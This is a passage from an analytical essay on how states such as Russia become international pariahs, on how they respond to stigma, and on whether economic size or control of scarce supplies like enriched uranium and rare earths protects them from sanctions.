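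Russia responded to its suspension by saying it had already left the Human Rights Council, and the Ukrainian ambassador replied that you do not resign after you have been fired. In October 2023 Russia ran for a seat on the council again and lost to Bulgaria and Albania. It still received 83 votes in a secret ballot, far more than the 24 states that had openly opposed its suspension. The two votes are not directly comparable, since the 2023 election had three candidates for two seats. Still, many governments seem to have minded Russia's presence less than their public votes implied.

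The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further than the UN. It suspended Russia's right of representation the day after the invasion. Russia gave notice on 15 March 2022 that it would leave, and the next day the Council's Committee of Ministers ended its membership immediately, the first expulsion in the organisation's history. No member had a veto. Smaller states have also left before others could remove them, as Greece's military government did in 1969 to avoid suspension. Much of the harm from Russia's expulsion fell on people in Russia, who can no longer take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it has done since 16 September 2022.

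Russia also lost positions that depended on elections. It lost its seat on the governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 2022, and in November 2023 its judge was not re-elected to the International Court of Justice, which had always had a Russian or Soviet judge. Positions that Russia held by treaty were much safer. It has remained a member of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, although *Russia, Pariah Statehood, and the Future of Global Economic Governance* expects it to have a bleak future in the main economic institutions. The paper calls Russia the newest pariah, in a group that includes North Korea, Cuba and Eritrea, but concedes that a state treated as a pariah by some can be a valued partner to others.

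In an unusual vote in February 2025, the United States joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposing a resolution written by Ukraine and its European allies, while China abstained. Washington had proposed a shorter text that did not blame Russia, but it abstained on its own resolution after European amendments added a reference to the invasion. The Security Council then adopted the original American version by ten votes to none. Russia voted for it, and Britain and France abstained although they could have vetoed it.

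The American change of position explains only part of the fall from 141 votes to 93, since a resolution on the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had received only 99 votes in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. But the change fits Saunders's account, in which the rules of an international society change through a shift in the distribution of power or a change of ideas within the state that promoted them. Russia had not become much stronger by early 2025, but the government in Washington had changed. President Trump later called it a mistake to have removed Russia from the G8, a group of leading industrial powers. In November 2025 he said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20 summit, which the United States was due to host. South Africa is a founding member of the G20, and the members had not voted to exclude it.

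As of October 2026, Russia still has its permanent seat and veto on the UN Security Council and belongs to the G20, but it is under extensive Western sanctions and remains outside the Council of Europe. The International Criminal Court has had an arrest warrant out for President Putin since March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, received him in 2024 without arresting him, and Trump met him in Alaska in August 2025. On Geldenhuys's scale, Russia is a second-order pariah in Europe. It meets only half the conditions for the first order, because the General Assembly has condemned it but the Security Council cannot punish it.

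### How targets answer stigma

The votes record what other states thought of Russia, but how much their disapproval matters depends partly on how the target responds to it. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work to states. It describes four parts of stigma: others label the target, attach a stereotype to the label, separate the target from themselves, and lower its status or treat it worse. Adler-Nissen calls those who do this an "audience of normals". This audience has no fixed membership, forms through the act of condemning somebody, and may fail to impose the stigma.

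Saunders sees a pariah as outside some international society, but Adler-Nissen thinks it has a place inside, because other states work out what counts as normal by pointing to the pariah as abnormal.

She describes three ways the target can respond and gives a case of each. One is to accept the stigma, as West Germany did. In the spring of 1945 the Allies forbade their soldiers to speak even to German children, a rule they relaxed in June. Over the following decades West Germany tied itself to Western institutions and later confronted the Nazi past in public. After unification, Germany gave up its currency for the euro. By the late 1990s its leaders had reinterpreted the stigma as a duty to defend human rights, by force if necessary, and Germany took part in NATO's Kosovo operation in 1999.

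In 2000 the other fourteen members of the European Union froze political contacts with Austria because the far-right Freedom Party had joined its government. Austria rejected the stigma, insisting that it was a normal European democracy. A state that rejects stigma accepts the norm but denies having broken it, and may point out that its accusers are no better. The fourteen gave up the freeze after about seven months.

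Cuba has taken pride in its stigma, treating American hostility as evidence of its independence and seeking esteem from other states that resent the United States. Adler-Nissen calls this counter-stigmatisation and expects it to split international society into competing versions.

Russia has used several of these responses at once. It justified the invasion as self-defence under the UN Charter, in effect accepting the norm but denying that it had broken it. It also claims to speak for a "world majority" against the West, which is closer to treating the stigma as a source of pride. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West from the Cold War to the annexation of Crimea, adds evasion as a fourth strategy. Resigning from a body that is about to expel you seems to be an example of evasion.

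The political scientist Rochelle Terman found that shaming often did more harm than good when she worked for an organisation concerned with women's rights in Muslim-majority countries, UChicago News reports. *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman, 2023) uses cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies to argue that the result depends largely on the relationship between the two governments. Governments denounce rivals freely because they risk little and may do the rival some damage. But people in the target country tend to see a rival's criticism as an attack on the nation, and their leaders can gain support by defying it. Criticism from a friend is more persuasive, but friends seldom offer it because they have a relationship to lose. Terman therefore concludes, in the interview *Why Shaming Other Countries Often Backfires, with Rochelle Terman*, that shaming is most common where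 it is least likely to work.

Reviewers emphasize different parts of the theory. Clark (2024), in a review in *International Affairs*, stresses existing relations between states. For Cronin-Furman (2025), in *Beyond the Backlash*, the central claim is that shaming may have little to do with wanting the target to improve. If that is right, a shaming campaign may give its senders what they wanted even if it changes nothing in the target country.

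Russia after 2022 seems to fit Terman's theory, since its rivals criticised it loudly and its friends hardly did. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, found that approval of Putin rose from 71 percent in February 2022 to 83 percent in March. That could be backlash, but wars often raise a leader's approval by themselves, and Russians had new reasons to be careful with pollsters. The part of the theory about friends has mixed support. In September 2022 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Putin in front of cameras that this was not an era of war, and within a week Putin ordered a mobilisation. American officials later said that messages from India and China had helped dissuade Russia from using a nuclear weapon. Those messages were warnings rather than shaming, and nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much they influenced Russia's decision.

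### Whether power makes defiance cheaper

Adler-Nissen expects that very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming, while a poor country recovering from civil war may have to adopt international norms to get help. Her three cases barely test this, because none of the targets was a great power when it was stigmatized. They do show that a state can defy stigma without being powerful. Cuba has done so for decades despite great losses, and Austria did so and lost fairly little. Germany kept accepting its stigma after becoming the largest economy in Europe, presumably because most Germans had come to share the norms behind it.

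There is better evidence that power discourages other states from imposing stigma in the first place. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China might have committed crimes against humanity in its far-western region of Xinjiang. That October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report. China had already retaliated against Norway after a Norwegian committee gave the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Beijing froze relations for six years, although the committee was independent of the Norwegian government. To restore them, Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. A small country offended by the prize could not have done Norway much harm.

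A powerful state can still care about its reputation. Russia campaigned to return to the Human Rights Council and lost, when it could have simply dismissed the Council as a Western tool. Great powers want elected posts and deference that smaller states may never have expected, so they have more status to lose.

How much a state suffers for defying others probably depends less on its size than on how much it needs from the states that condemn it. North Korea needs almost nothing from Western governments, which have little left to withhold, so it can defy them about as freely as Russia can. Russia's size also gave it a choice of other partners, and its veto ensured that the Security Council would never order them to stop dealing with it.

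## Economic size as protection, tested on Russia since 2022

The Security Council could not order anybody to stop trading with Russia, so each government decided for itself how much trade to give up. If economic size protects a target, its effect should appear in those decisions.

A government that bans trade with another country takes customers and suppliers away from its own companies, so cutting off a bigger trading partner does more harm at home. The harm also depends on the size of the economy imposing the ban. Exports of $50 billion equal 5 percent of output in a $1 trillion economy, but only 0.2 percent in a $25 trillion one.

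The target can also turn to other partners, who gain by staying out of the sanctions. A seller that has lost half its customers will accept a lower price, and each remaining buyer gets a better deal as others leave. The last few countries are therefore likely to be the hardest to persuade to join.

### A formula for the target's loss

Suppose a country exports goods worth X a year and a share s of them goes to the countries that impose sanctions. It redirects a portion r of those goods to other buyers, who demand a discount d. Its yearly loss is then:

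Loss = X × s × [(1 − r) + r × d]

Inside the brackets, 1 − r is the share of the affected goods that goes unsold, and r × d is the share of their value lost to the discount on the rest. If X = 100, s = 0.6, r = 0.75 and d = 0.15, the sanctions affect goods worth 60. A quarter of them, worth 15, go unsold, and the discount on the other 45 costs 6.75, so the total loss is about 21.8. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular country.

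If the discount doubles to 30 percent, the loss rises to 28.5 percent of export revenue. If the coalition had been buying 90 percent of the target's exports, and the target could redirect only 30 percent of those at a 15 percent discount, the loss would be 67 percent. Iraq was close to the worst case after August 1990, when the Security Council ordered every state to stop buying Iraqi oil and Iraq's neighbours closed the pipelines.

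The target's size affects s, r and d, though not always in the target's favour. A small exporter may be able to redirect all its sales to one willing buyer, as Cuba did when the Soviet Union bought its sugar. A very large exporter needs very large buyers, and few countries besides China and India could have absorbed the oil that Europe stopped buying from Russia.

The formula also assumes the world price stays the same. When a major exporter sells less, the price tends to rise, and the exporter earns more on what it still sells. Russia had a record current-account surplus in 2022 for roughly this reason. On the other hand, the formula leaves out frozen savings and lost access to imported machinery, which may do more lasting damage than lost sales.

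### What the large datasets find

Whether size affects the success of sanctions is harder to establish than it sounds, because scholars disagree about what success is.

The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), examined 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. It scored each episode on two four-point scales, for how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in about a third of cases.

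In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had claimed in 115 cases, and accepted only five. Of the other 35, he found that direct or indirect force had settled 18, that eight showed no evidence of the target making the concession, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the edition, answered him in the same journal in 1998, and he replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

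Much of this dispute is about whether sanctions deserve any credit when military force was also involved. Pape's count is the better guide to whether sanctions can work alone, but it is less useful for judging whether they help alongside other pressure, a question he deliberately set aside. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists and sceptics have both cited the original study to support their positions.

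Another dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), includes threats that senders never had to carry out. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so lists of imposed sanctions consist mainly of stubborn targets. In *Economic Sanctions*, a survey of the field, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report that targets change their policies in over half of cases when threats are counted. But TIES also contains many trade disputes, which Pape excludes because a concession over tariffs is weak evidence of whether a state would abandon a war.

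The Global Sanctions Data Base is the largest of the collections, with 1,547 cases in its fourth release (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, 2025). Its judgements of success come mainly from official statements by the senders, who have an interest in claiming victory when they give up, and its compilers advise caution about these statements. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020), who introduced the database, found that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell.

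| Collection | Years | Cases | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 174 | About a third |
| Pape's recount of their earlier edition | 1914–1990 | 115 | 5 cases, or about 4 percent |
| TIES | 1945–2005 | About 1,400 | About a quarter when imposed, over half with threats |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1950–2023 | 1,547 | 30 to 50 percent, as its compilers told EXEL Magazine |

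Most of the evidence on relative size is about who gets sanctioned. In the years covered by the Global Sanctions Data Base, the chance that one country had sanctions on another was about 6 percent. Felbermayr and colleagues find that this chance rises by about one percentage point when the sender is very large compared with the target. Before the 1970s the effect was slightly negative. They suspect that large countries could get their way in that earlier period by threatening small ones, and that globalisation has since given small countries more alternatives. They have not tested this explanation separately.

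So senders do prefer smaller targets, although the preference looks modest. This preference also makes the success rates a poor guide to how well sanctions would work against major powers. Most senders in these collections had much larger economies than their targets, which Felbermayr and colleagues give as one reason sanctions usually cost senders little. These cases therefore don't show that sanctions on China would be cheap or would succeed a third of the time.

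Complete bans on trade are rarer still. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that they eliminate about 64 percent of trade between the country imposing the ban and its target. They affected 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but have affected fewer than one pair in a thousand since 2003. Governments now mostly freeze assets and ban travel, which costs them much less.

Other characteristics of a target may matter more than its size. According to Hufbauer's figures in Cato Unbound, sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where sender and target had been on cordial terms and in 18 percent where they had been antagonists. The success rate against autocracies was 27 percent. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5. Russia in 2022 was an autocracy on bad terms with the senders, so sanctions would have been unlikely to change its policy even if it had been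 a much smaller country.

### What the coalition did to Russia

In the last days of February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia had built up the reserves partly as insurance against sanctions, but had kept much of them in the currencies of the countries most likely to impose sanctions. The rouble quickly lost more than a third of its value. The central bank raised its interest rate to 20 percent and restricted transfers abroad, while oil and gas income kept arriving. By May the rouble was stronger than before the invasion.

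Most of the frozen Russian money is in the EU, chiefly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze open-ended, having previously renewed it every six months. Its leaders could not agree to lend the money to Ukraine, partly because Belgium feared having to repay Russia alone.

In March 2022, the EU also removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It did not remove Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, or Gazprombank, because European companies needed them to pay for energy. It removed Sberbank that June.

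Restrictions on oil took longer, and the EU stopped most imports of Russian crude by sea only on 5 December 2022. On the same day the G7, the EU and Australia introduced a price cap, under which their shippers and insurers could handle Russian crude for other countries only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income while its oil continued to be sold, which in the formula means raising d without lowering r.

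The coalition designed the cap this way to keep Russian oil on the world market. Russia was pumping about a tenth of the world's supply, so a complete cut-off would have raised fuel prices in every country that imposed it. This is strong evidence that economic size protects a country, because the coalition chose a weaker measure in advance to limit the harm to itself.

Russia evaded much of the oil price cap by assembling a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and non-Western insurance. The EU and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025, but the United States did not.

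On 22 October 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, which together produced about half of Russia's oil, and warned foreign banks and companies that they could face penalties for dealing with either company. Large refiners in India and China paused some purchases of Russian oil. By December, Russia's main export blend was selling for over $20 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, a discount of roughly a third.

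The coalition was still adding names four years into the war. On 16 November 2026 the EU listed another 12 people and 101 organisations, which the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026) links to Russia's war finances and shadow fleet. They include nearly 50 Russian banks and financial institutions. They also include companies in the United Arab Emirates, China, the Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian petroleum products, according to Report's *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities* (2026). Britain has become the first country to sanction all ten of Russia's largest oil producers, according to UA.News' *The EU has imposed sanctions on Russian oil refineries, banks*. The EU's November list also includes some of Russia's largest refineries, which suggests that governments had moved gradually.

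### How much trade Russia lost

Yalcin and colleagues call the sanctions on Russia the most comprehensive ever imposed on a major economy. They estimated the effect on trade with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their economic size and the distance between them, and then looked for deviations from those predictions. Their data cover trade among many countries from 1960 to 2023.

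The 2022 and 2023 sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent relative to its trade with those that did not. The researchers who made this estimate consider the reduction rather small. But the estimate covers only about a year of the EU's oil ban, and the effect grew later. By 2025 the EU's imports from Russia had fallen by more than 80 percent from their level in early 2022, according to Eurostat.

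The effect varied a lot between sanctioning countries. It was strongest for the United States, which had little to lose, since Russia accounted for less than 1 percent of its trade in goods in 2021. Among the main sanctioning countries, it was weakest for Japan and Britain. Within the EU, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland cut their trade with Russia most, while Malta's seems to have increased. Poland's case suggests that trade alone doesn't decide how far governments will go, because it had relied heavily on Russian oil but was also close enough to Russia to feel threatened.

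China, India and Turkey did not join the sanctions. Converted into percentages, the model's coefficients imply that China's trade with Russia rose by about 40 percent, India's by about 140 percent and Turkey's by about 22 percent, beyond the diversion that sanctions would normally cause. Yalcin and colleagues warn that these figures are relative to other countries and could change with the comparison group. They think deliberate government action is more likely than coincidence to explain the increases. They also suggest that the gains might even outweigh Russia's losses from the sanctions, but this is speculative because they did not calculate those losses.

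Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India's combined share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26 percent in 2021 to close to 75 percent in the first quarter of 2023. Total trade between Russia and China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, then fell somewhat in 2025. In practice, this trade is the "insulation" that *Why Institutional Isolation Fails* describes.

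Gas was different because a pipeline to Germany cannot deliver to China. Gazprom, the state gas company, lost most of its European sales and in 2023 reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. But Russia had cut off many of those customers itself in 2022, so sanctions caused only part of the loss. UA.News' *The EU has approved a new package of sanctions against Russia* reports that the European Commission has since rejected an American proposal to resume buying Russian gas as part of a possible ceasefire.

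Washington has also tried to deter others from staying out of the sanctions. A December 2023 order exposed foreign banks to sanctions for financing Russia's arms industry, and Chinese banks became slower and more selective about Russian payments. In August 2025 President Trump added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but he put no such tariff on China, which was buying at least as much. Several considerations were involved, including a trade truce with Beijing, but it looks very much as if the larger economy was treated more gently for the same conduct.

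### The Russian economy since 2022

In April 2022 the World Bank expected Russia's economy to shrink by 11 percent that year. It shrank by little more than 1 percent, then grew by over 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Growth fell to about 1 percent in 2025. The economy shrank by 0.2 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2026, then grew by 1.3 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, according to Rosstat figures in UA.News' *Russia's GDP grew by 1% in the third quarter of 2026*.

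Putin gave investors a more flattering summary on 1 December 2026. Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) quotes him forecasting growth of over 11 percent across four years and putting unemployment at 2.2 percent. The four years are presumably 2023 to 2026, which leaves out the contraction of 2022. Very low unemployment is also an ambiguous sign of economic health, because hundreds of thousands of men have gone to the front or emigrated.

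Wartime GDP growth is a poor measure of how well people live, because making shells adds to GDP but the shells don't raise living standards. Much of Russia's growth came from government spending. That spending now seems to be producing less growth, judging by the title of a November 2026 review, published in Finnish by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), *Russian Production Grows Slowly Despite Sizeable Increases in State Spending*.

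Prices rose by about 12 percent in 2022, 7 percent in 2023, 9.5 percent in 2024 and 5.6 percent in 2025. To slow inflation, the central bank held its interest rate at 21 percent from October 2024 until June 2025, which made borrowing very expensive for companies outside the arms industry. The rate was still 16 percent at the end of 2025.

Russia's federal deficit was around 2 percent of GDP in each of the first three years of the war and reached 2.6 percent in 2025, about five times what the government had originally planned. Lower world prices and a stronger rouble, as well as sanctions, reduced oil and gas revenue by roughly a quarter that year. The government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent in January 2026.

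Some of the recent damage to Russia's economy comes from Ukrainian attacks rather than sanctions. The attacks reduced Russian refinery output by 18 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Lebanon24's Arabic article *Ukrainian Strikes Put Pressure on the Russian Economy*. The article also describes a widening deficit, another increase in military spending, and a central bank that blames drone strikes for lost capacity and pressure on prices. Economists estimating the effect of sanctions in 2026 have to separate it from the effect of these attacks.

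### Imposed, costly, and so far unsuccessful

Russia's size did not prevent sanctions. Governments had threatened them for months before the 2022 invasion and imposed them within days of it, so by the standards of TIES the threat had already failed.

The sanctions have also hurt Russia. It lost access to about half its central bank's reserves and most of its best gas market, it sells its oil at a discount, and it pays more for many imports. Its size and its partners made these losses bearable. In the formula, r was high for oil because China and India could buy so much of it.

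Despite sanctions, Russia continued the war through 2026 and did not give up its claim to the Ukrainian regions it had annexed. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, sanctions scholars agreed almost universally in 2022 that sanctions would do serious economic harm but would not make Russia leave Ukraine, and most supported severe sanctions anyway. Sanctions that fail to change a country's policy can still make future threats more credible and might discourage the next invader. That defence is reasonable but hard to test, because deterred invasions cannot be observed.

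Pape argues that even weak states usually resist sanctions, because nationalism makes people willing to suffer, administrators find substitutes for missing goods, and rulers shift the burden onto their opponents. Iraq lost nearly all its export income in 1990 and still did not leave Kuwait until an army drove it out. Russia's size is therefore a poor explanation for the failure of sanctions to change its policy. Size seems to have reduced the harm the sanctions did, but Russia might well have defied them even if the harm had been greater.

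*What are EU sanctions against Russia?*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the measures are also meant to weaken Russia's ability to wage the war. Pape would call that economic warfare, which he distinguishes from sanctions because it tries to reduce a country's military strength rather than persuade its government. He would judge it by the change in military production. Russia has produced far more weapons since 2022 than before, so the measures did not stop its arms industry from growing. They may have slowed that growth or made the weapons worse, since missile makers had to buy Western chips through intermediaries at higher prices.

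### What it would cost to do the same to China

China would be a harder test than Russia of the claim that economic size protects a state. Russia is a major military power and a huge fuel exporter, but in 2021 its economy was about a tenth the size of China's and much smaller than the sanctioning coalition's. The EU's goods trade with China was worth about €730 billion in 2024, nearly three times its goods trade with Russia in 2021.

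Vest and Kratz (2023), in *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, a report for the Atlantic Council and the Rhodium Group, considered what the G7 might do if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan. In their most severe scenario, sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk, not counting China's foreign reserves. The loss of income would be smaller than this total, because some trade would continue through other channels and companies would eventually find other suppliers.

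In *What If?*, a 2023 study for the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, Baqaee and colleagues estimated lost income directly, though only for Germany. They calculated that if trade with China stopped abruptly, German national spending would fall by about 5 percent in the first months, then settle 1 to 2 percent below its previous path. The short-run loss would be comparable to Germany's losses in the financial crisis or the pandemic. A gradual separation would cost less.

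In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output, and would reduce American output by 6.7 percent and Chinese output by 16.7 percent. The estimate includes the effects of fighting and the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, so it measures the cost of war more than the cost of sanctions. But it suggests that if China invaded, governments would already face enormous losses when deciding on sanctions, so the additional cost might deter them less.

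None of these studies shows that sanctioning China would be impossible. A 5 percent fall in spending is a severe recession, but governments imposed comparable losses on their own economies to contain Covid-19. They seem much less willing to accept such losses in peacetime. The United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent in April 2025 and cut them to 30 percent within about five weeks. China's control of rare earths gave it further leverage that year.

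## Strategic importance as protection, with exemptions and reversals

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) reports that China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024. That was roughly a thousandth of its total exports, yet when China restricted these sales in 2025, American manufacturers ran short within weeks. A supplier's protection depends less on its size than on how long its customers would need to replace it, so even a small one may be safe for years if nobody else makes what it sells.

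### Control over hubs

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn other countries' reliance on a network against them. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, so a few nodes become hubs that carry most of the traffic. SWIFT, the bank messaging network, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted a faster and safer replacement for telegrams, not a way to enforce sanctions. But a bank gains little by leaving SWIFT today unless the banks it deals with leave too.

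A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States could read much of the world's internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making American internet companies disconnect a foreign country. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the EU had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and could use SWIFT for sanctions only when all its members agreed.

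This kind of power differs from market size, because a state with a modest economy could in principle control a hub. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this power in terms of an "actor" exploiting its position in a network, so the definition can include companies as well as states.

The theory also implies that a target with a hub of its own can retaliate in kind. Farrell and Newman thought in 2019 that only the United States, the EU and increasingly China had such hubs. China has since acquired more of the legal powers needed to use them. When its rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010, Beijing denied that there was an embargo. In October 2025 it published rules that claimed authority over foreign companies' products worldwide if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Farrell's newsletter,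 Programmable Mutter, describes the rules as a deliberate copy of American export controls.

Fishman proposes three tests for a true chokepoint. One country or a close alliance must dominate the market, usually with a share near 90 percent, customers must have no short-term substitute, and the country or alliance must be able to do much more harm to others than to itself. American tariffs often fail the first test because the United States takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports and exporters can sell to other countries.

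These are tests of whether a state can use its position to coerce others. A weaker position is probably enough to protect a state from exclusion. A sender will hesitate to exclude a supplier with a fifth of the market, or even less, if the other suppliers have no spare capacity.

### Rusal

On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies he controlled, including Rusal, which made about 6 percent of the world's aluminium. Aluminium was easy enough to find elsewhere, since China makes more than half of it, but Rusal's plants were much harder to replace at short notice. Its refinery in Ireland supplied European smelters with alumina, the powder they use to make aluminium. The price of aluminium rose by about 30 percent in two weeks. According to a US Treasury document, Rusal's subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica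 and Guinea faced imminent closure.

The Treasury began to yield after 17 days. On 23 April it gave companies until October to wind down their dealings with Rusal and said it might lift the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. It then extended the deadline several times and removed Rusal and two related companies from the sanctions list on 27 January 2019.

In return for the delisting, Deripaska cut his stake in Rusal's parent company, En+, from about 70 percent to just under 45, and both companies accepted boards with a majority of independent directors. According to Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019), the companies also agreed to continuing audits, certification and reports, and Deripaska himself stayed under sanctions. Many members of Congress thought this was too little. The House voted against the delisting by a large majority, but opponents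 in the Senate won only 57 of the 60 votes they needed.

The Treasury maintained that it had wanted to end Deripaska's control of the companies, which had never been its main target. That explanation is a little convenient, because the Treasury offered terms only after the price had jumped. But the sanctions did change who controlled Rusal. This was possible because an owner can be separated from his company, and a government can hardly offer a state the same deal.

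Rusal's protection also wore off. The United States put a 200 percent tariff on Russian aluminium in 2023 and banned imports of it in 2024, and the EU began phasing out imports in 2025. Buyers had had years to find other suppliers, and none of these measures caused anything like the alarm of April 2018.

### Rosatom

Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, sells enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear reactors, in a very concentrated market. *Doublespeak in US sanctions law*, a 2026 Indian Express article, cites International Energy Agency figures for shares of the world's enrichment capacity: Russia 40 percent, the British-German-Dutch company Urenco 33 percent, China 15 percent and the French company Orano 12 percent. Most Western capacity was already committed under long-term contracts when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

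Western governments made exceptions for Rosatom from the start. The EU has never sanctioned the company. In July 2026, German authorities approved the expansion of a fuel plant at Lingen that works under licence from a Rosatom subsidiary. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the state environment minister, Christian Meyer, said there were no legal grounds to refuse because the EU had not sanctioned Rosatom. The United States sanctioned Rosatom's chief executive and other senior managers in January 2025, but not the company as a whole.

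Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, more than two years into the war. The law lets the Energy Department issue waivers when a power company has no other source or when imports serve the national interest. The waivers must end by 1 January 2028, and the ban then runs without exceptions until the end of 2040. In September 2026 President Trump signed a law that allows tariffs of up to 100 percent on leading buyers of Russian oil and gas, such as China and India, but exempts American imports of Russian enriched uranium.

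American purchases of Russian enriched uranium have not fallen. US reactor operators bought about 3.28 million separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment) from Russia in 2025. That was almost 26 percent of their total purchases, up from 17 percent a decade earlier, according to nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026). The Indian Express reports that imports have risen steadily since the invasion, from $830 million in 2022 to $1.02 billion in 2025, but The Insider gives only $624 million for 2024. Some of the later increase may be stockpiling before the waivers end.

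Russia has been cautious about using its leverage. In November 2024 it restricted enriched uranium exports to the United States in response to Washington's ban on Russian uranium, but it also allowed exceptions, and deliveries continued.

### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles. China mined 60 percent of the magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Other countries depend on China mainly for refining, because ore mined elsewhere often goes there for processing.

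In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Ford temporarily closed a factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon looked for other supplies of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. Washington retreated on tariffs in May, about five weeks after China imposed the controls, and Fishman attributes the retreat to the shortage. Falling markets and retailers' warnings of empty shelves also put pressure on Washington, so it is hard to say how much the rare earths contributed.

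On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies mostly owned by Chinese firms already on its restricted list. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell products if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of their value. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and the two sides suspended most of these measures for a year, including the US rule announced a month earlier.

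Both governments kept substantial restrictions. The United States still barred sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods only from 57 to 47 percent, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a Romanian report. (The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, for reasons unrelated to China.) China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April, so it can still slow deliveries to particular customers without announcing new restrictions.

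The truce has lasted through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027. Later that month it extended, until 27 January, a separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that general licensing and a ban on exports for American military use remain in place. US officials complain that China has not delivered everything it promised at Busan. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over what it considers excess manufacturing capacity.

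Estimates of China's leverage can be exaggerated. Fishman cites US Geological Survey research that found that losing 30 percent of the American supply of the rare earth neodymium would reduce US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. Neodymium was not one of the seven elements that China restricted in April 2025, although many neodymium magnets contain dysprosium or terbium, which were. The US economy grew that year despite the shortages. The controls harmed particular factories enough to change American policy, which takes much less damage than causing a recession.

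### Saudi Arabia

In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. At a Democratic primary debate in November 2019, Joe Biden promised to make the Saudis "the pariah that they are". After taking office, he published an intelligence assessment that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. He also ended American support for Saudi offensives in Yemen, barred 76 Saudis from the United States and refused to deal directly with the crown prince, but he did not impose sanctions on him.

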